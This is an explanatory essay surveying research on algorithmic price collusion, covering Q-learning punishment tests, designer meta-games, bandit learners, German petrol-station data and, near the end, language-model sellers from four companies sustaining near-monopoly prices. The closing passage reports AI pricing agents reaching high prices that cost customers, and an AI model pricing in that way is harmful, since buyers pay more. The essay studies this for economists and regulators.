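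Each program also explores by picking a price at random with probability e^(−0.000004*t*) in period *t*. Every price is random at the start, about one in seven is random after 500,000 periods, and fewer than one in fifty are after a million. The policies settle only once exploration has almost stopped. Calvano and colleagues ended a session when neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

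Across 1,000 sessions, the two programs earned on average 85 per cent of the extra profit available from full monopoly pricing. The average fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

The researchers paired the two programs and set all the conditions under which they learned, but did not choose the final prices, which varied from session to session. They gave both programs the same settings. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that high prices of this kind require designers to coordinate such settings.

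### A forced price cut

Economists usually call high prices "collusion" only when the threat of a price war sustains them, so that a seller that undercuts would lose more in the war than it gains from the cut. Without such a threat, a program that keeps its price high may simply not have learned that a lower price would earn more.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs would retaliate against a price cut. After the programs had finished learning, they forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period, and then let it follow its learned policy again. The rival cut its price in the next period, and the two prices climbed back together, usually within five to seven periods. When the original price was 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 per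 cent of cases, the program that had undercut made less total profit than if it had kept its price.

The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting and then resume cooperation. They noted that after a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. If the programs were merely drifting back to their usual prices, there would be no obvious reason for prices to fall further first.

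### The response to a price rise

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then switched off learning to examine fixed policies. They reproduced the original findings. The average collusion index was 0.668, and when they forced one program to cut its price, its rival also lowered its price in 1,013 pairs.

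Then they forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and both prices then returned as before. Such a cut would do little to protect a cartel, since a seller that raises its price already loses customers to its rival. The economists Epivent and Lambin had found the same reaction earlier.

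This result is suggestive but not decisive. Both sides of the dispute accept that many textbook punishment strategies respond to any departure from the agreed price, upward or downward. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) still regard the collusion as genuine, though they find it puzzling that programs would learn by trial and error to punish price rises.

The audit also examined why prices return after a price cut. When both policies are fixed, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so play must eventually settle or repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or the same cycle of prices, called an *attractor*. Prices in those 914 pairs would return after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut is not evidence that the programs were punishing it. The attractors came at least partly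 from training, since pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices in only 70 per cent of trials and took 14 periods on average, compared with five for the trained programs.

The original study had found nearly the same pattern, with 92 per cent of sessions returning from every starting point, and had interpreted it as a reliable way of restarting cooperation. Either interpretation fits, because a strategy that punishes briefly and then forgives would also return from every starting point. A single attractor therefore removes one argument for punishment but isn't evidence against it. It matters more whether the rival's response makes undercutting unprofitable.

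### Why one cut loses money and a plan makes it

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-period price cut reduced the cutter's total profit in 946 of the 1,024 pairs. On average, the cutter gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 in later periods. A seller earning 0.322 a period has a discounted future profit of 0.322/0.05 = 6.44, so the net loss is a little under 3 per cent of that.

But the forced program goes straight back to its learned policy, which takes it through the price war and the climb back. A seller that planned its deviation could also choose a better price in each later period. Suppose a planner finds these three entries in its rival's table:

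1. The rival is charging 1.78. The planner cuts to 1.58 and earns 0.35, and the rival responds by charging 1.54.
2. The planner charges 1.51 and earns 0.25. This combination of prices happens to lead the rival to charge 1.93.
3. The planner charges 1.66 and earns 0.41, and the rival goes back to 1.78.

Repeating this cycle earns about 0.34 per period, compared with 0.322 for keeping the price at 1.78. The planner chooses the price war in the second step because it leads to higher profits later.

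Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best possible plan against each program's fixed table. These plans raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response to their partner, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

Against a rival that always charges 1.775, a seller can earn at most 0.353 a period, about 10 per cent more than the 0.322 it earns when both charge that price. A seller in such a pair could therefore gain 17.5 per cent only by getting the rival to charge more than 1.775 some of the time. This is possible because much of each program's table is almost untrained. As exploration fades, play concentrates on a few situations, and the estimates for the rest depend on a handful of early samples or on the starting values. A planner can search these poorly trained entries for mistakes to exploit.

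If limited exploration is the reason, spreading the same amount of training over more situations should make coordination harder. When the number of prices in the audit rose from 15 to 200, the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. But Calvano and colleagues still found 70 per cent of the extra profit with 100 prices, so the size of this effect probably depends on how the programs train.

The gains from planning seem to contradict the 2020 study, which found both programs playing a best response in about half the sessions and concluded that they left very little scope for exploitation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two studies measured different things. They read the earlier test as checking whether a program could gain by changing one price in the situations that arise in normal play and then returning to its own policy. A program can pass that test and still have a profitable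 plan that leaves normal play.

Some of the 17.5 per cent may also come from the audit's training, which ran for a fixed two million steps and regularly restarted from random prices. Five pairs trained without restarts and with the original stopping rule still left an average gain of 10.4 per cent. This sample is small, but it suggests that more complete learning reduces the opportunity without removing it.

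The best plan requires the rival's complete table and a rival that never reacts by learning. The audit shows that the rival's response would not deter an ideal opponent, but a real competitor might not find the plan.

### Partners and strangers

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether the programs had learned a general strategy for keeping prices high by pairing fixed programs from different training runs. In 2,000 random matchings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, a level that corresponds to a price of about 1.53. Programs whose original pairs had converged to the same price scored about the same with each other, 0.138. The programs had overfitted to their training partners, as the laser-tag players did in Lanctot and colleagues' experiment.

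This shows that the coordination is specific to the pair. The pair may still use punishment, because a punishment strategy can also be specific to a pair. If one program punishes every departure from a price of 1.78 and another punishes every departure from 1.70, they will start a price war as soon as they are matched.

Another of the audit's tests has a similar problem. The programs faced a scripted seller that would keep its price high until they undercut it and then charge the Nash price forever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut it. But with learning off they could not find out how this new opponent would respond, so the test is weak evidence of whether they could punish a familiar partner.

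The collapse is also temporary if the programs keep learning. Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, left learning on and turned exploration off. The share of extra profit fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered to somewhat below its original level. The recovery took less than a tenth as long as the original training. A regulator that broke up an established pair, or a firm that replaced its program, might therefore disrupt high prices only for a while.

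The length of that period depends on how often sellers change prices. The original training took about 850,000 periods on average when exploration faded somewhat faster than in the main experiment. At one price change every five minutes, that is eight years, and a tenth of that is nearly ten months. *Artificial Collusion*, which den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel published in June 2026, concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. Firms could do most of the training in simulation first, but their programs would then enter the market without having trained against each other.

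### High prices without a threat

Programs that cannot punish a rival for cutting its price can also learn to charge high prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) tested two programs that had no memory of past prices and placed no value on future profit. Their products were identical and cost 2 to make, and customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was at most 10. The Nash equilibrium prices were 2.03 and 2.13, just above cost. In 100 runs, the programs settled at a median price of 8.34 and never below 5.06.

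At 8.34, each seller earns half of 6.34, or 3.17, and could nearly double this by charging slightly less. The programs don't do so because each one updates only its estimate of what the price it just charged will earn. Every estimate starts unrealistically high, so each program tries one price after another and lowers its estimates as it goes. If the rival happens to be charging less when a program tries a price, the estimate for that price falls especially low and stays low even after the rival raises its price. Prices stop changing when both programs charge the same price and each earns at least as much as its estimate for any other price. This happens more easily at high prices because two sellers with matching prices earn more there.

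Asker and colleagues then let the programs calculate what every untried price would have earned against the rival's actual price. All 100 runs settled at a price of 2.13 in about 105 periods. Because this calculation requires detailed knowledge of demand, they also tested programs given only the information that demand does not rise with price. These settled at prices between 2.03 and 3.84, so even this limited information removed most of the increase.

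Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how two learners' mistakes can reinforce each other. In their simplest market, production costs nothing and each seller charges either 2 or 0.5. The profits, with the first seller's listed first, form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Second seller charges 2 | Second seller charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First seller charges 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.25 |
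| First seller charges 0.5 | 1.25, 0 | 0.625, 0.625 |

When the programs occasionally experiment, prices can go through a cycle:

1. Both charge 2 and earn 1. Their occasional experiments with 0.5 earn 1.25, so their estimates for the low price rise.
2. One program's estimate for 0.5 passes its estimate for 2, and it switches. The other now earns nothing at 2 and soon switches too.
3. Both earn 0.625, so their estimates for 0.5 fall. They rarely try 2, so their estimates for it hardly change and still mostly reflect the time when both were charging it.
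4. The estimates for 0.5 fall below those for 2, and both programs return to the high price at almost the same time. They earn 1 again, which seems to confirm that 2 is the better price.

Each program explores independently, but its profit depends on what both do, so their estimates go wrong together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. More exploration can prevent it, but perhaps only at rates few designers would use. In one version of their prisoner's dilemma, about two-thirds of moves had to be exploratory to guarantee defection, while researchers typically have programs explore on a tenth of moves or fewer.

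In this account, as in Asker and colleagues' own explanation of their results, the programs learn too slowly about prices they seldom charge. Banchio and Mantegazza use the account to explain those results. They proved that if a program updates its estimates for all prices at the same rate, it will find the dominant choice in any game that has one, meaning the choice that is best whatever the other players do.

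| Explanation | What keeps prices high | Are memory and patience necessary? | What should lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Undercutting starts a price war that costs more than the cut gains | Yes | Hiding past prices from the programs, or making them value only current profit |
| Correlated errors | Both programs misjudge the two prices in the same way and return to the high one together | No | Much more exploration, or updating every price at the same rate |
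| Untried prices | Outdated estimates hide the gain from undercutting | No | Calculating what untried prices would have earned |

### Does patience make the difference?

In 2023, Calvano and colleagues defended their interpretation with a test based on the difference in the third column. They noted that the unrealistically high starting estimates in Asker and colleagues' experiment make a program explore systematically, because it tries another price whenever one earns less than estimated. Their own programs start with neutral estimates and explore at random. They compared the two methods in a market where the unit cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2.

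With random exploration, programs without memory almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs that had memory but placed little value on future profit also charged competitive prices. When they valued future profit enough, they earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit. But with high starting estimates, prices were high even when the programs had no memory or placed almost no value on future profit.

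This is the best evidence for punishment, because if the programs in the original experiment had simply failed to evaluate low prices, impatient ones should have failed too. The comparison is imperfect, as the 2020 study acknowledged, because changing a program's patience also changes the relative weight it gives to new information. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, also found that even among patient programs, a significant part of the price increase had nothing to do with punishment. In their experiments, adding random exploration reduced prices only a little.

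The audit cannot settle this, because its programs all had the same degree of patience. It also covers only one demand formula and only programs that store their estimates in a table. Programs built on neural networks may learn different strategies.

The findings are compatible if the programs learned a limited kind of deterrence. During training, a program could learn that an isolated price cut loses more profit than it gains, which matters only if the program gives weight to future profit. It would be much less likely to find a profitable sequence of several prices before exploration faded. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the rival's response may discourage simple cuts, but they object to treating it as a threat that would deter an optimising seller.

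Q-learning can also produce a clearer punishment rule than the ones in their tables. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), which studied a different market game, used a program that had learned to respond to a deviation by charging the Nash price for one period. Some researchers are still designing remedies against punishment. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) targets the threat of retaliation, which it argues sustains collusion. Its method may help less where prices are high mainly because the programs never tried the alternatives.

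When prices are high because each program evaluates only the price it charges, a single owner may be able to bring them down. In Banchio and Mantegazza's two-price market, a program that evaluates both prices every period will learn to charge 0.5 whatever learning method its rival uses, and the rival will then have to follow. But the owner who makes this change earns 1.25 until the rival reacts and 0.625 after that, compared with 1 while both charge the high price, so an owner who understood the fault would have a financial reason not to fix it.

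## Do the designers have to coordinate for prices to rise?

Even an owner who profits from a pricing program's faults may want to replace it with one that earns more. Carissimo and colleagues found that if two competing owners each kept looking for such improvements, they would end up with programs that charge nearly competitive prices. They conclude that the steady high prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiment require *algorithm orchestration*, meaning that designers jointly choose their programs' settings to raise profits. If they are right, pricing programs don't reach such prices by accident, so the prices are evidence against the people who configured the programs.

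### A game between designers

Carissimo and colleagues study a *meta-game* in which two designers each choose the hyperparameters, or settings, of a Q-learning program. The programs then compete in a market, and each designer's payoff is the average profit their program earns.

The market is simpler than Calvano and colleagues'. Each program charges a whole-number price from 0 to 6, and production costs nothing. Customers all buy from the program with the lower price, *p*, and buy 6 − *p* units in total. If the prices are equal, the programs split the sales.

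| Price that both sellers charge | Profit for each | Profit from charging 1 less than the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 (monopoly price) | 4.5 | 8 |

Undercutting pays at every shared price above 1, so one-shot competition drives the price down to 1 or 0.

Each program sees only its rival's last price, so it keeps 7 × 7 = 49 estimates instead of the 3,375 in the earlier experiment. The designer sets three numbers: the learning rate, the discount factor, and the share of random moves, which stays fixed for the whole session. Each number has ten possible values, which gives a designer 1,000 possible settings and two designers a million pairings. Carissimo and colleagues ran every pairing 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time. This took about 4,630 days of computing, which they finished in a week by using many processors at once. They counted profits from the first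 round, so a program's experiments cost its owner money.

### One equilibrium and a lopsided frontier

Each setting was a best response to the other in only one pairing, where both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. This setting was also the best response to most of the other settings, so a designer could often pick it without knowing what the rival had chosen.

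With these settings, at least one program picks a random price in nearly half of all rounds, and profit two rounds away counts only about 5 per cent as much as profit now. Prices jump around, and average profit is slightly above the competitive level.

Designers who cooperated could do better by choosing a pairing on the *Pareto frontier*, where neither can earn more without the other earning less. These pairings are all asymmetric. One program learns fast, explores often and gives future profit a lot of weight, while the other learns slowly, explores little and gives future profit little weight. The second program earns more. In some pairings, this is because it learns to exploit the first one's random prices.

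Neither the equilibrium nor the frontier contains the steady high prices that the argument is about. Carissimo and colleagues infer that such prices need coordination too, since designers would already have to coordinate to reach the noisier pairings on the frontier. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Designers who compete choose settings that are best responses to each other.
2. The settings that produce steady high prices are not best responses.
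3. Steady high prices therefore show that the designers coordinated.

### Which profits count?

A firm that trains its program in simulation cares only about what the program earns afterwards. In an appendix, Carissimo and colleagues recalculate the meta-game on that basis. They take each program's final table, turn exploration off, and estimate its profit, assuming that prices come up as often as they did during training.

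In the new equilibrium, the exploration rate rises from 0.278 to 0.44 and the discount factor from 0.22 to 0.99. (The appendix gives the learning rate as 0.22 and says this matches the main experiment, but the rate there is 0.12.) More exploration makes sense when experiments are free. The high discount factor matters more, because patient programs were the ones that learned high prices in Calvano and colleagues' tests with random exploration. But the appendix doesn't report the prices in the new equilibrium, so we don't know whether competing designers who train their programs first would end up with high ones. The estimate is also rough, because many of the training prices were random at an exploration rate of 0.44, whereas two programs that had stopped exploring would settle on one price or a cycle.

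Carissimo and colleagues reply that judging programs after training already assumes coordination, because the programs have to train together. But a firm can train its program against a copy without telling anyone. The firm's main problem is that its program will then face one it hasn't trained with, and programs that haven't trained together compete at first.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied that problem with a meta-game in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs in a market like Calvano and colleagues', then sorted the programs by how well each colluded with its training partner and how well it held up against an opponent that exploited it. In the meta-game, each designer chooses a type of trained program and the learning rate it will use in the market, where programs that trained together never meet.

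Competing designers still reached high prices. After 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes, sellers earned about 70 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing in one equilibrium, and about 50 per cent in another where designers randomise among several types of program. In other tests using language models as sellers, two combinations of prompt and past history formed equilibria with GPT-5 mini. Profits were close to the monopoly level, although these games lasted only 50 rounds and allowed only four prices.

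The Q-learning result is fragile. When one seller's costs were 1 and the other's 0.8, the lower-cost seller's designer chose more competitive programs and the collusion did not last. Profits also rose less when both sellers' costs were 0.8, or when the programs started with pessimistic expectations. The result also depends on the menu of programs, in which training was free, both programs in a training pair had identical settings, and nine of the ten options came from the same training procedure. The experiment shows that designers who choose selfishly from this menu can keep prices high, but not that they would have come up with the menu independently.

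### Slow learning as a selfish choice

Competing designers may also want high prices to last even if they know that competition will eventually end them. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, count profits during learning, as Carissimo and colleagues do in their main experiment, but they let each firm choose only its program's learning rate. The programs use gradient ascent, and each chooses between a high and a low price. In one example, a firm's profits are:

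| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges the high price | 8 | −3 |
| Firm charges the low price | 9 | −1 |

The low price is better for each program whatever its rival charges, so both will certainly end up charging it. Switching to it gains 1 when the rival's price is high and 2 when the rival's price is low. As one program moves towards the low price, the other's gradient therefore gets steeper and it follows faster. A firm with a fast learner undercuts its rival sooner, but it also shortens the time that the rival's price stays high enough to undercut.

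If both programs start with a 90 per cent chance of charging the high price and the firms discount future profit at a rate of 1, the equilibrium learning rate is about 0.48. The programs then take about 2.5 units of time to become fully competitive, by which point profit is worth 8 per cent as much to the firms as it was at the start. Customers therefore pay elevated prices for most of the period that the firms care about, even though the firms have no agreement and each has chosen its best response to the other.

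Whether the designers have to coordinate depends on the market. When a firm gains more by undercutting a high-priced rival than by matching a low-priced one, it always wants to learn faster, so slow learning is not an equilibrium. The programs also have to start with high prices. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues note that in Lamba and Zhuk's model, where firms choose rules for reacting to each other's prices, prices can stay high permanently in equilibrium.

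### Settings the simulations left out

Every setting in the strategy space that Carissimo and colleagues describe has a fixed exploration rate. Their simulations show that a rate of 0.278 beats the other fixed rates when the rival uses the equilibrium setting, but they can't show that it beats a rate that starts high and then falls. The simulations therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that fading exploration, which Calvano and colleagues used, is not a best response. A designer might well prefer a falling rate, since the program would give up profit on experiments while it still had a lot to learn and then stop. But stopping also has a downside against a rival that never stops changing, and only a simulation could show which effect is larger.

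The length of the game also matters. A program that followed Calvano and colleagues' exploration schedule would still make 85 per cent of its moves at random after 40,000 rounds, so it would presumably do badly in this meta-game. But a program with only 49 estimates to learn could stop exploring far sooner.

Carissimo and colleagues also found the equilibrium using one family of programs in one market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. They accept that real markets are unlikely to look like this. They say their greatest limitation is not knowing which pricing algorithms companies use. They recommend evaluating algorithms case by case, because there may be infinitely many kinds to compare.

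### From a bad setting to an agreement

Even if the settings that keep prices high are poor choices for a firm acting alone, two firms could both have chosen them without coordinating.

The designers might not have looked for the best response. Few firms will simulate a million pairings, and an engineer in a hurry will use a default or copy a published example. Fading exploration is a likely default. Carissimo and colleagues tabulate four earlier studies of Q-learning in two-seller markets, and three of them used it, so two engineers who had read the same literature could easily make the same choice. Shops also have a commercial reason to avoid the equilibrium setting, since customers would probably dislike a shop that picked more than a quarter of its prices at random.

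Uncertainty about the rival can also change a designer's choice. Carissimo and colleagues tried simplified versions of the meta-game in which a designer averages over the rival's possible settings. In two of these, the equilibrium exploration rate was 0.05 or 0.15, compared with 0.278 in the full game. A designer who chooses a rate below the full game's equilibrium may therefore just be unsure of the rival's settings.

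The firms might also buy the same software, in which case one supplier chooses the settings for both programs. This fits the word "orchestration" better than anything two separate engineers would do. Carissimo and colleagues are especially worried about online platforms that supply pricing programs to their own sellers, because a platform may gain from setting all of them jointly. But a supplier might also give every customer the same default without considering how the programs would interact. That supplier has still set the terms on which the programs learn, though perhaps nobody intended the high prices. The sellers may not even know that they share a supplier. Whether any of this is legally an agreement is a separate question.

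### Sellers that ignore each other

Programs can reach high prices even when they have no information about their rivals. Suppose each seller's sales are 2.5 − its own price + 0.4 × its rival's price, and production costs nothing. The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.08. Each seller estimates demand only from its own prices and sales.

If the rival's price varies independently around 1.56, the seller finds that its sales are about 3.125 minus its own price, so its best price is 3.125/2 = 1.56. But if the two sellers happen to test the same prices at the same time, each finds that its sales are 2.5 − 0.6 × its price. Raising the price seems to lose fewer customers because the rival raises its price too. The best price is then 2.5/1.2 = 2.08, which is the price a cartel would choose.

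Hansen, Misra and Pai (2018), in *Bandits and Collusion*, presented these two benchmarks and asked which would apply to sellers using bandit algorithms, a family that includes the slot-machine rule UCB1. According to their *Frontiers: Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), the outcome depends on how informative a price test is. When random variation in sales is large compared with the effect of price, long-run prices match the Nash equilibrium. When the tests are precise, prices rise above that level and can reach the joint monopoly price. Precise tests make it easier for two similar algorithms to change their prices together, while random variation in sales tends to make this harder.

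The sellers' methods may not have to match exactly for prices to stay high, which weakens the objection that running the same method is itself a kind of coordination. Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Naive Algorithmic Collusion*, found that a small amount of asymmetry or randomness, for example in how UCB chooses between equally good prices, may not be enough to prevent persistent high prices. Their learners have no information about the game, perhaps not even that a rival exists.

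Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied a simpler method that they say many firms use. Each seller first charges random prices, chosen independently of its rivals. It then repeatedly fits a demand curve to its own sales and charges the price that looks best. They proved that if the sellers' early prices fall within a certain region of similar prices, every seller ends up charging more than the competitive price. This happens without punishment, communication or explicit coordination, so in this model, at least, high prices don't require designers to coordinate.

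### Would a competing seller ignore its rivals?

It is less clear whether a designer would choose such a program. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) compares sellers that ignore rivals' prices when estimating demand with sellers that include them. Sales vary randomly, and every seller makes small random changes to its price to keep learning.

When all the sellers ignored their rivals and explored less over time, prices could settle anywhere in a wide range. In simulations where two sellers reduced their exploration on the same schedule, most runs ended above the competitive price, and some came close to the cartel price. When the schedules differed, prices clustered around the competitive level. A seller that explores much more than its rivals estimates demand better, so each seller has a reason to explore more than the others. If all of them keep exploring at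 a constant rate, prices become competitive and the sellers lose some revenue by exploring.

A seller that includes rivals' prices in its estimates avoids that loss. It learns the true demand while its exploration fades, and it does better than a seller that ignores rivals' prices, whatever the others do. So in the only equilibrium, every seller includes its rivals' prices in its estimates and charges a competitive price.

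This supports Carissimo and colleagues' main idea in a different market and with a different kind of learner. Designers who choose selfishly get competitive prices, and the nearly collusive outcomes depend on the algorithms exploring in matching ways. Wu and Zeevi think such a match is unlikely in practice without explicit coordination. That conclusion seems too strong, because a common default or supplier would also produce a match. They cite Cao and Hu's finding that sellers sharing an AI model can reach prices above the competitive level. In Wu and Zeevi's model, sellers know the general form of the demand curve, and those that take rivals into account can see every rival's price.

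### Faster learners

Q-learning programs learn slowly, which was one reason to doubt that they could reach high prices in a real market. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested two programs based on neural networks, which update their estimates for many prices at once. The programs shared no parameters, and each received only market prices and its own profit. After 50,000 periods they earned on average about 30 per cent of the extra profit from monopoly pricing, though individual runs ranged from 10 to 60 per cent. Calvano and colleagues' programs earned more but needed about a million periods.

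Frick also forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and the cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of tests. This figure alone is weak evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, because it was 41 per cent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level and a cut could bring little gain anyway. Frick's plots of the responses are more convincing. They show that when a cut was unprofitable, the rival lowered its price for one period and then both prices climbed back. When a cut was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a per cent.

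Although the two programs ran independently, they used the same settings, so they were not configured separately. But profits stayed above the competitive level even when Frick changed the settings by more than a factor of ten, which suggests that designers would not need to tune them carefully together. Frick assumes that both firms have already decided to use such programs, so the experiment doesn't test whether a competing designer would choose one. At one price change an hour, 50,000 periods would take nearly six years.

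### A test for price data

Carissimo and colleagues propose a way to check from prices alone whether two Q-learning programs have the settings that competing designers would choose:

1. If the prices show no random variation, reject the idea that the designers are at the equilibrium, because programs at the equilibrium keep exploring.
2. If the prices vary but the two sellers' prices have different distributions, reject it too, because both designers choose the same settings at the equilibrium.
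3. If the prices vary and have similar distributions but are on average far above the bottom of the range, conclude that the designers are colluding.
4. If they vary, have similar distributions and are low on average, the data are consistent with competing designers.

They suggest comparing distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If one seller charges 2 or less in 70 per cent of rounds and the other does so in 55 per cent, the gap at that price is 15 percentage points. An investigator would also compare the observed prices with prices simulated for competing designers, colluding designers and programs that explore less over time.

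Honest sellers could easily fail the test. Two shops with different costs or different software will usually have different price distributions. Wu and Zeevi's competitive sellers explore less over time, so their prices would eventually look too steady. The same is true of a shopkeeper who sets a fair price by hand and leaves it alone. Carissimo and colleagues list competitive pricing among the possible explanations for steady prices, so failing at that step doesn't show collusion. A steady high price doesn't show that the designers coordinated, either. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes Q-learning sellers that keep high prices after they stop experimenting, because neither ever tries undercutting the other and so neither learns that it is profitable.

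Real prices also vary for reasons unrelated to exploration, such as wholesale costs, stock levels and sales promotions. This variation could make a steady cartel margin look like noisy pricing. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ignores the order of the prices, so it can't distinguish a regular cycle of 1, 2, 3 from random draws from those three prices. A cartel could add random variation deliberately, but it would still have to keep its average price low to pass, unless the investigator overestimated the sellers' costs and therefore the competitive price.

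Carissimo and colleagues also suggest that regulators should require firms to show that they tuned their programs to maximise their own profit alone. Regulators could then examine the designer's decision directly, and could expose a platform that sets its sellers' programs jointly. But a firm that had innocently accepted a supplier's default might have no evidence to offer. The firms with slow learners in Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' model would meet the requirement, since each picks its learning rate purely for its own profit, but their customers would still pay the higher prices.

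## Pricing software in real markets and in court

Germany publishes the kind of price data an investigator would need. Since 2013, its petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a federal transparency unit, and phone apps pass the prices on to drivers. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study what happened to petrol prices after AI pricing software went on sale there.

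### German petrol stations

The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from changes in how each station priced (summarised in Clark and Ershov, 2023). They tracked how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of those four weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors say the software became widely available.

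Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect profit, such as having better managers. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidise software for all its stations, but has little reason to base that decision on one manager's skill. By this estimate, adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15 per cent.

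If software raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station without competitors should gain as much as any other. In the working-paper version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found no significant change for stations that were alone in their postcode area. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38 per cent, when both adopted, but did not change when only one did. The working paper identified adopters by three measures instead of the later version's four, counted 30 per cent of stations as adopters and put the average rise at 9 per cent. The average effect therefore depends on how adopters are identified, but the later version gives nearly the same figure, almost 40 per cent, for small markets where every station adopted.

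Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, each station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. Assad and colleagues take this as evidence that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable. The stations' behaviour looks more like punishment than that of the laboratory programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested, which cut their prices after a rival's price rise as well as after a cut. But it also looks like ordinary price matching, which Shell had offered in Germany since 2015.

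The delay of a year is hard to interpret. Even a station that changed its price 20 times a day would make only about 7,300 changes in a year, while Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. Vendors say their programs first train on past records, which would shorten the process. Managers may also have taken a year to trust the software, although vendors say most customers let it run without intervention.

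Price records can't show how the software worked. The researchers do not know which program any station ran, or whether two neighbours had the same vendor. The 38 per cent could come from two programs that learned separately, from one vendor's program setting both prices, or from fixed rules that match every price cut. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software firm. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would at least show which vendor's software each station uses.

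### Would people hand over their prices?

Owners also choose whether to use such software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* studied this choice with 300 people who played sellers for money. Two sellers each picked a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper one if it charged at most 4. A third of the participants always set their own prices. Another third could hand their pricing to a program for a whole match, and the rest could get the program's advice and override it.

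The researchers had trained the program by Q-learning and then frozen its strategy. It charged 4 if both sellers had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charged 1. A seller who undercuts its 4 by charging 3 earns 180 in that round instead of 120, but only 30 in the next, when both charge 1. The total over the two rounds is 210, compared with 240 for charging 4 both times. Participants practised against the program and saw figures on how well it had done for others.

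| Average market price | First match | Fifth match |
|---|---|---|
| People set their own prices | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| People could hand over pricing | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| People could take advice and override it | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Between 45 and 86 per cent of participants used the program, depending on the version and the match, but fewer did so as they gained experience. When both sellers in a market let the program set their prices, they always charged 4. But in about half the markets where any seller did this, only one did, and human rivals often undercut the program. Sellers who took advice tended to follow the program's price down after a cut, but often didn't follow it back up.

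As in Germany, prices were high only when both sides adopted a program. But people who could choose whether to use one ended up with lower prices than people who had no program, so a laboratory result for two programs may overstate the danger in a market where owners can keep revisiting that choice. A firm that has paid for software and connected it to its tills probably reconsiders less often than a laboratory participant.

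### Sellers that run different language models

Competing sellers may also buy pricing software from different vendors. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put language models from four companies into a four-seller version of Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Each was its company's cheapest model, with reasoning at the lowest setting. Lee instructed each model to maximise long-run profit and gave it a table of the last 20 rounds and its own short notes. The models could not communicate with one another. Their parameters stayed fixed, so they could adapt only within each 200-round game.

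| Sellers | Average price | Share of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers earned low profits mainly because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. An investigator who looked only at profits would have mistaken this for fierce competition.

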